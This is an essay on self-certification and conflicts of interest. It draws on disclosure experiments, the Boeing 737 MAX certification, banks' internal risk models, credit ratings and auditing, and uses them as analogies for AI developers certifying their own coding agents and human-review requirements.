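In Crawford and Sobel's simplest example, if what the speaker and listener want differs by one point on a 100-point scale, the speaker's report can have at most seven meaningful grades. With a difference of five points the maximum is three, with ten it is two, and with 25 or more the listener learns nothing. A cautious safety team can therefore lose its influence even when every warning it gives is right, because executives come to expect warnings from it.

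The developer's statements to outsiders have the same weakness. A company that gains whenever customers drop human review will always want to call its agent "ready", whether or not it is. If the company loses nothing by doing so, the claim gives customers no information about the agent.

### Declaring the stake

Listeners often don't know exactly what an expert wants, although Crawford and Sobel assume they do. One popular remedy is to make experts declare their conflicts of interest, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can make advice worse. In their experiment, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in jars or advised someone who did. The advisers could examine the jars closely, whereas the estimators saw them for about ten seconds. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high.

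The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $20.16 on average when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 when they did. Estimators who knew seemed to discount the advice a little more, but not enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate more. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned.

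The coin experiment had a flaw. Even unbiased advisers guessed too low, so exaggeration sometimes brought the advice closer to the truth. In a dissertation with the same title, Cain reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices. They were less prone to this error. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated by about $31,000 when it was secret and about $52,000 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised earned over a third less when they knew about the conflict.

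FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one direct repeat of the 2011 work, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and marks it successful. Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure, but Sah found little or no support for the predicted effects on the people they advised, such as less accurate estimates.

The effect of disclosure on advisers also depends on the setting. In another series of experiments, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) is less hopeful. It argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

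Disclosure may also have little effect on experienced readers. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 838 reviewers at a medical journal, covering 1,480 manuscripts. Telling reviewers about the authors' conflicts did not change how they rated the papers. The reviewers may have ignored the information, or they may have judged the methods well enough not to need it.

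Anthropic's admissions that it has commercial incentives are a poor safeguard on their own, because they give outsiders a reason to discount its certificates but no way to work out by how much.

### When silence counts as bad news

Outsiders could in principle force a self-interested developer to reveal everything, if the developer can withhold evidence but can't fake it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed this for sellers in 1981.

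In a hypothetical market, ten developers have each tested an agent and found a different number of serious faults, from zero to nine. If none of them publishes, buyers assume each agent has the average of 4.5, so developers with four faults or fewer gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent developers have between five and nine faults, or seven on average, so those with five or six publish too. The average among the remaining three is now eight, so the developer with seven publishes, and then the one with eight. Only the developer with nine faults is still silent, and buyers can infer its result.

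The argument holds only if buyers know that the results exist, can verify published ones, and treat silence as bad news, and if publishing has few downsides. Several of these conditions fail for AI agents. Customers can rarely repeat a developer's tests, and publishing the details of a security fault may help attackers. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 2021 and found that people weren't suspicious enough of silence, and that those with bad results often got away with hiding them.

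Even perfectly sceptical buyers can't tell whether silence hides a bad result if they don't know which developers ran the test. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. In a market where systems have from zero to nine faults, each number equally common, half the developers might never have run the test, and buyers can't tell which half. Developers who find six or more faults will keep quiet. Buyers will reasonably assume that a silent developer's system has about 5.4 faults on average, so a system with nine faults looks much safer than it is.

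AI developers can run many tests, and outsiders seldom have a complete list. To them, a company that ran 12 tests and published them all looks the same as one that ran 20 and left out the worst eight. Drug companies can leave failed trials unpublished in the same way. If developers had to announce each test before running it, buyers would know when a result was missing and could assume it was bad. But buyers who aren't harmed when a system fails have little reason to ask about missing results.

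## Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft makers have certified much of their own work for decades, overseen by a regulator that can ground their aircraft. The best-documented failure of this arrangement is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator and others, so outsiders know far more about how Boeing made its decisions than about how any AI developer has made comparable ones.

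### How the FAA delegates certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American airliner before an airline can fly it. It has delegated part of this work for more than 50 years, as regulators in other countries also do, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Since 2009 Boeing has worked under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which a unit of the company's own employees acts for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the scheme. A new design goes through roughly these steps:

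1. Boeing and the FAA divide the job of showing that the aircraft meets the rules into separate certification plans.
2. The FAA decides which plans to supervise itself and which to hand to Boeing's ODA unit. It is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones.
3. Boeing's ordinary engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. On a delegated plan, an authorised representative in the ODA unit decides on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence shows compliance.
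5. The FAA reviews some of the unit's work, depending on the risk, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
6. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can also let the unit issue.

Boeing employs and pays the authorised representatives. Under an older system, they reported directly to FAA specialists. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), they report to the managers of the ODA unit, who also work for Boeing. A Boeing vice president ran the unit during the MAX programme. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had roughly 45 staff, while the unit had about 1,500 members.

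The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### How MCAS passed certification

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In December 2011 it agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision was worth between $200 million and nearly $400 million to Boeing on this contract alone.

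The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down when a sensor shows it pointing too high. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds.

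The following June, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The MAX has two such sensors, but Boeing delivered it with MCAS relying on one.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, later told the House committee he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

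Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but his colleagues discounted them and he did not tell the FAA.

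The FAA knew that MCAS existed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that information about it had reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody at the agency could easily see what it meant. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, while key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not.

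On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the log. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

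An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

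### Pressure on the representatives

Senior managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which one of them called an "excitement generator". In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its ODA unit about "undue pressure", and more than 520 members took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% perceived such pressure, and 80% of those had perceived it more than once. About 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between judging designs for the FAA and being Boeing's own experts on them.

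Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That offers little reassurance if more than a quarter feared the consequences of reporting it. But the 39% figure doesn't show how often the pressure succeeded. Respondents may have counted anything from an impatient email to an order to sign, and the survey covered the whole unit, including people who never worked on MCAS.

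The regulator's staff felt pressure too. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Still, Boeing evidently could have influenced a decision even if the FAA had made it instead.

### What would have gone wrong without delegation

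Much of what went wrong did not depend on delegation. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. The pilots represented Boeing to that group, and the FAA made the training decision itself. Even if the FAA had also done the rest of the certification itself, it would still have relied on Boeing for the facts about MCAS.

The rules were also weak. They did not require Boeing to share the ten-second test result, and Boeing told the committee that it hadn't shared it for that reason. The FAA treated the MAX as a new version of a design it had approved in 1967, so it examined mainly what had changed. It also exempted the MAX from needing a modern crew-alerting system, accepting Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification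 had complied with the regulations. If they were right, an honest certifier could also have approved the aircraft.

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. The House committee cites the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on Boeing's 787 as examples. In both cases, FAA specialists thought the design was potentially unsafe and broke the rules, but their managers overruled them. This problem might have been worse without delegation, since those managers would have made more of the decisions.

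Ending delegation would also have worsened the FAA's staff shortage, at least at first. The inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA had no effective way to determine how many people it needed to oversee companies like Boeing. The FAA would have needed many more engineers to take back 79 plans. Delegation may also have contributed to the shortage by letting the FAA and Congress put off hiring.

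Delegation creates a conflict of interest. At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. If each had independently had a 50% chance of reporting it, all four would have kept quiet only about 6% of the time. So they probably had a reason in common, such as loyalty to the company, fear for their jobs, or the absence of a rule that required them to report it.

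Delegation is meant to keep the regulator informed of what the manufacturer knows by giving some of the manufacturer's staff a duty to the regulator. At Boeing, staff with that duty received the information but did not pass it on, which defeated the purpose of the scheme.

It is harder to say whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had kept the review of MCAS instead of delegating it. The international panel thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a closer look at this new use of the stabiliser. But after a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA's review had missed the omission. Delegation seems to have removed a decent chance of catching a dangerous design that would have existed anyway.

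### The defence of delegation, and the trouble with one disaster

In January 2020, a panel of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary reached a much more favorable conclusion. The panel, the Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, found in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) that the certification system was effective and delegation was sound, though it recommended improvements. The experts it interviewed all thought that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this view was "utterly incorrect".

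Democratic staff wrote the House report using internal emails and whistleblowers' documents. The Special Committee called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not aim to find fault. It presumably learned less about what Boeing had hidden, but it looked at the whole system instead of starting from the two crashes.

Its main evidence was that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. This is less persuasive than it looks because the 2019 figure leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened that financial year but to foreign airlines. The 346 deaths in those crashes would be about 35 per 100 million if divided by the roughly one billion people who fly in the United States each year. The starting year was also unusually bad, with three major crashes. Even a fair comparison would reflect better engines, training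 and air traffic control as well as certification.

Critics who cite the MAX have a similar problem, since they chose it because it failed. Suppose a regulator has approved 50 designs under delegation (the numbers are invented). If each approved design has a 2% chance of being fatally flawed, there is a 64% chance of at least one disaster among the 50. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is over 99%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after learning of at least one disaster, put the chance of the higher rate at only about 61%.

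A full count would be far more informative, since we would expect one flawed design in 50 at the first rate and five at the second. Judging delegation would still require comparing these designs with similar ones that the regulator had certified alone. No such comparison exists for modern airliners, because regulators everywhere delegate.

The 737 MAX is only one case, but it is enough to show that a manufacturer's employees do not always pass on a dangerous test result, even when they owe the regulator a duty, and that the threat of ruin does not always keep a manufacturer careful. It also shows which safeguards failed and in what order, which a count of accidents would not.

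### What Boeing paid

In 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA investigations, many of them about its failure to correct known problems. It paid $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it didn't improve. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the period when most of the violations happened. The investigations also found that Boeing's representatives had acted for the company when they should have been acting for the FAA, so the settlement barred the two most senior people in the ODA unit from advocating for Boeing. In 2021, the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalty because Boeing had missed some of its targets.

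In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA over the MAX. Most of it was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of those killed in the crashes. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which prosecutors based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain it will be caught. In 2022 Boeing paid another $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors. The same year, a jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors had charged, a former chief technical pilot.

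Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. These sums are small compared with the cost of the grounding, which exceeded $20 billion, so Boeing lost far more by hiding MCAS than it saved by avoiding simulator training.

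### Reform and relapse

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can act on an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each new member of an ODA unit, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain critical features. Managers who interfere with unit members can be fined.

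The act also set up an expert panel, which reviewed over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on more than 250 interviews. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere with its members or retaliate against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs. It also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and made 53 recommendations.

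On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland. None of the 177 people on board died. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug during a repair and left out four bolts when they closed it. Nobody had recorded the removal. Ed Pierson, a manager at the same factory, had warned in June 2018 that tired employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established processes. He asked Boeing to stop the production line, and it refused. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to the two crashes.

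The door plug failure suggests that taking certification away from the manufacturer is not enough. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, and FAA inspectors had signed the certificate for every new MAX since. The Alaska aircraft was only a few months old, so it must have had an FAA certificate. An inspector at the end of the production line was unlikely to notice missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

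In August 2023, the FAA had tried to return the authority to Boeing. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post, the inspector general found that this plan had no objective criteria. Inspectors had been finding more problems on the 737, and the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. The door plug accident halted the plan.

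In September 2025 the FAA began a more careful trial, in which Boeing and FAA inspectors certified new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. That month the agency also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for earlier violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

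On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue all of these certificates. The FAA (2026) explained that production quality findings had been "comparable" in the weeks when Boeing issued them and the weeks when the FAA did. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years in May 2025. The returned authority covers finished aircraft, and Boeing still can't approve new designs such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own.

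Having Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks is a better test than most regulators attempt, because both judged the same kind of aircraft from the same factories over the same months. But Boeing knew it was being tested and had a strong reason to be strict until it got its authority back. The trial was also too short to provide much evidence about rare defects. If each side had certified 200 aircraft, and Boeing missed serious defects on 1% of them while the FAA missed them on 0.5%, the expected difference would be one aircraft.

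### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble Boeing most closely in having information that outsiders lack. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and the FAA apparently saw none of them. An AI developer can just as easily keep its test results internal. Some Boeing employees had a formal duty to the regulator, but no AI developer has staff in that role. METR's researchers at Anthropic come closest, but they have no regulator to report to.

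Schedule pressure is also similar in the two industries, and may be worse in AI. Certifying the MAX took five years, while OpenAI gave SecureBio four days to examine what Astra could do in biology.

A closer parallel is that both industries rely on people to step in. Boeing's case for MCAS assumed that pilots would notice a malfunction and correct it within seconds, though its own test had cast doubt on that. A developer that counts on users to stop a misbehaving agent makes the same kind of assumption. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, roughly matches Boeing's simulator test, except that Anthropic published the result.

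The Boeing case differs from the coding-agent company's in who sets the safety standard and who can enforce it. Aviation has a detailed standard that the manufacturer didn't write, under which a failure that could destroy an airliner should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The coding-agent company chose its own definition of a serious fault. The FAA can also ground a fleet, while no US agency has clear power to make an AI developer restore human review.

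Aviation also has independent investigators, who recover flight recorders and publish their findings. They traced both MAX crashes to MCAS, and regulators grounded the aircraft partly because the crashes were similar. Nobody has a similar duty to investigate when an AI agent's code leaks a clinic's records. Self-certification of AI agents therefore lacks most of the checks that exposed the problems at Boeing.

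The coding-agent company could measure its agent's failure rate in a way that Boeing never could with the MAX, provided it keeps checking a sample of the agent's work. Airliner crashes are so rare that even a dangerous design may fly for months without one, and the MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first. A coding agent does thousands of tasks a day, and most of its mistakes are minor. Its maker can also switch human review back on within minutes.

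## Finance and the certifier's paymaster

Bank lending provides thousands of forecasts that can be checked against outcomes, whereas the 737 MAX is a single case and can't be used to measure how often manufacturers misjudge their own products. A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and learns within a year whether the borrower did. Economists have used records like these to compare certifiers that gained a lot from a favourable result with others that gained little.

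### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators require a minimum because a failing bank can hurt depositors, taxpayers and other banks. Shareholders often prefer less, since borrowing raises their returns in good years and other people bear some of the losses in bad ones. For a loan to a company, the minimum is

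$$\text{capital} = 8\% \times \text{risk weight} \times \text{loan}$$

Basel I, an international agreement from 1988, gave unsecured company loans a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of these loans. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, but the bank needed no more capital to lend to them, so the rule rewarded risky lending.

Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A fixed formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. A bank needs about €6.09 of capital per €100 if its estimate is 0.54%, but €5.19 if it is 0.38%, so a more optimistic forecast saves it money.

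Regulators usually rely on banks' own figures because banking is too complex for them to analyze themselves (Houben, 2018, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*). An AI developer that evaluates its own model is in much the same position as these banks, though the banks were supervised more strictly. They had to use a model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it, and then had to validate it every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made close supervision difficult.

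### Two forecasts for the same borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested whether German banks' forecasts became more optimistic when capital requirements depended on those forecasts. They used the central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach, moving their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved the models.

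For a few years, a company could have one loan from a bank whose forecasts determined how much capital the bank had to hold, and another from a bank whose forecasts didn't yet affect its capital requirement. Both banks forecast the chance that the company would default within a year. Behn and colleagues found that these forecasts were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them. The result held after they allowed for differences between banks in each year.

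The forecasts that counted also underestimated defaults. They averaged 1.8%, while 2.1% to 3.0% of the borrowers defaulted each year. The forecasts that didn't count averaged 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% of those borrowers defaulted. The recession can't easily explain the difference, which persisted through the recovery.

The table divides the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by the bank's forecast. Capital is for €100 of unsecured lending.

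| Forecast chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the forecast | Capital based on forecasts | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The forecasts were furthest off for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small reduction in the forecast saves the most capital under the formula. Honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern, because a group chosen for its low forecasts will include many that are low by accident. If they were the whole explanation, though, the group with the highest forecasts should have defaulted less often than predicted, and it defaulted more often. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than the rules required for the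 unsecured part of these loans.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Forecasts for existing loans did not fall significantly when the loans moved to the new approach. But forecasts for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by a wider margin than those for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. One possible reason is that bankers left out unfavourable impressions that no supervisor could check, such as doubts about a company's managers.

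The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. A test can rank systems correctly and still score all of them too favorably. An AI developer's evaluations might likewise correctly show that a new agent is safer than the last one but understate how often both fail.

The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Still, it suggests a useful check on any certifier, which is to see what it does when its own money is at stake. If the coding-agent company tells customers they can drop human review but keeps it for its own billing system, the customers should probably keep it too.

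### Banks that were short of capital

A bank whose capital is close to the legal minimum gains more from an optimistic risk estimate than a bank with plenty. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. Their estimates also did less to explain the interest rates they charged, so the estimates seem to have been less informative as well as more optimistic.

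Accounts differ on the size of the bias. In an earlier draft, Plosser and Santos reported that banks' estimates of a borrower's chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%. Slides titled *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* say that the bias can reduce risk-weighted assets, the denominator of that ratio, by up to 20%, which would raise the ratio by 25%. Both sources give upper limits, so the usual bias must be smaller.

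*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares banks' forecasts of their trading losses with the losses themselves. This tests the forecasts' accuracy in a way that comparing two banks' views of the same borrower can't, because a disagreement doesn't show which bank is right. Each forecast is a value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. For example, a bank might report that it will lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. If the forecast is accurate, the bank's losses should exceed that figure on two or three days in a 250-day trading year.

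When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure on substantially more days in the following quarter. In their 2014 first draft, Begley and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital tripled the number of such days. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concluded that banks' own risk measures are least informative when accuracy matters most.

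Turbulent markets could explain this without any bias, because they reduce capital and cause surprise losses at the same time. Begley and colleagues therefore also examined a sudden change that the Basel rules create in a bank's expected gain from underreporting. The results supported the view that banks were underreporting to save capital.

Those rules already penalized inaccurate forecasts. Under the version then in force, a bank normally multiplied its value at risk by at least three to work out its capital. The multiplier rose if losses exceeded the forecast on five or more of the last 250 trading days, and reached four at ten days. But a year of daily results is barely enough to catch a bank whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as it claims. If days are independent, a bank that reports a 1% daily chance of exceeding its forecast when the true chance is 2% has about a 44% chance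 of avoiding the penalty, while an honest bank has about an 11% chance of incurring it.

In the German data, the optimistic bias disappeared among the banks with the most capital, and it was weaker at larger banks and at those that earned more from business other than lending. It was also weaker for the few borrowers rated by an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's forecast with the rating. If AI developers respond similarly, outsiders should be most suspicious of a developer that badly needs the revenue and least suspicious where someone else has measured the same risk.

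### A floor under the models

In December 2017, the international committee that writes the Basel rules agreed to limit how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under its "output floor", a bank adds up its risk-weighted assets (RWA) using its models and again using the regulator's standard weights, and then applies

$$\text{RWA} = \max(\text{RWA}_{\text{models}},\ 0.725 \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}})$$

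The committee also set minimum values for some of the models' inputs and stopped banks from using the most flexible kind of model for loans to large companies. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025, and it is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

The floor applies to a bank's total, so high weights on some loans can offset low ones on others. For an unsecured company loan with a standard weight of 100%, it comes to €5.80 of capital per €100. If regulators applied it to each loan, capital for the safest-looking German group would rise from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. Capital for the second group would also rise to €5.80, well short of the €7.80 needed.

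The main attraction of a floor is that regulators can apply it without proving that the bank was biased. But it also raises the capital a bank must hold against loans to borrowers that really are safe, and a bank already at the floor gains nothing by forecasting accurately. In a theoretical model, the economist Colliard shows that banks constrained by a floor lend less. This pushes up interest rates, tempts other banks to adopt optimistic models, and may increase risk overall. He prefers to penalise banks that reported low risk and then suffered unusually large losses.

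An AI regulator could set a similar floor under human oversight, for example by requiring the coding-agent company to have engineers review at least 5% of changes, chosen at random, regardless of its own test results. At $20 a review, that would cost an average of $1 per change, which customers with safe agents would pay too. Unlike the bank floor, these reviews would produce evidence about whether the company's forecasts were right.

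### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). When Moody's charged issuers but S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

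This is good evidence that the payer influences the certificate, though it comes from a single switch by one agency. It doesn't show that the later ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974, and its ratings were compared with another agency's, not with defaults. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a later comparison of an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. Their ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

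John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared ratings with later results in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts divided into slices, and the safest slice is the last to lose money. Rating agencies used models to estimate how much of the pool could receive the top rating, AAA. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model implied.

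The agency later had to downgrade the CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. An experienced analyst can have good reason to adjust a model's result, since they may know something the model leaves out, but in that case these CDOs should have done as well as the rest. The adjustments also tended to be largest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA slice, as one would expect if the agency was helping its clients reach a target.

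The coding-agent company could run the same check on itself. It excused two faults after its agent failed a test, and its managers will probably make other exceptions. If it recorded every exception, it could later see whether the agents it approved that way caused more trouble than those that passed outright.

### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies have always replied that their business depends on investors' trust. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this claim in 2003 on about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies delayed bad news to please important clients, bond prices should have fallen further before those clients' downgrades than before others. Covitz and Harrison found no sign of this and concluded that reputation influenced the agencies more than the conflict of interest did.

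Their result and the CDO evidence can both be right. They studied ordinary corporate bonds, which investors had known for decades and could price for themselves. CDOs were new and complicated, a few banks brought the agencies much of this business, and the failures didn't appear until house prices fell. An agency that rated them too generously could earn fees for years before anyone noticed.

Competition can also weaken reputation. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and predicted default less accurately. AI agents seem to have more in common with CDOs than with ordinary bonds because they are new, hard for buyers to assess and sold by companies that compete fiercely.

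### Auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the previous year's audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Andersen lost most of its clients and soon collapsed too. The risk of losing its business had not been enough to keep it careful.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect and discipline auditors and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, hires the auditor, but the company still pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms regularly, according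 to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress left this out.

The evidence for the ban on consulting is weak. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from other services and whether they warned investors that a struggling client might not survive. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) found no significant link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees for two services that Congress had restricted, designing financial computer systems and internal auditing. They did find a link with some other fees. Companies choose their auditors and what to buy from them, so neither study rules out bias. An auditor may also fear losing the audit fee itself, which the ban did not address.

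The evidence for inspections is stronger. Some foreign governments did not let the new American board inspect their countries' auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings about struggling clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so inspection can apparently improve an auditor's work even when the client still pays for it.

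### The Gujarat experiment

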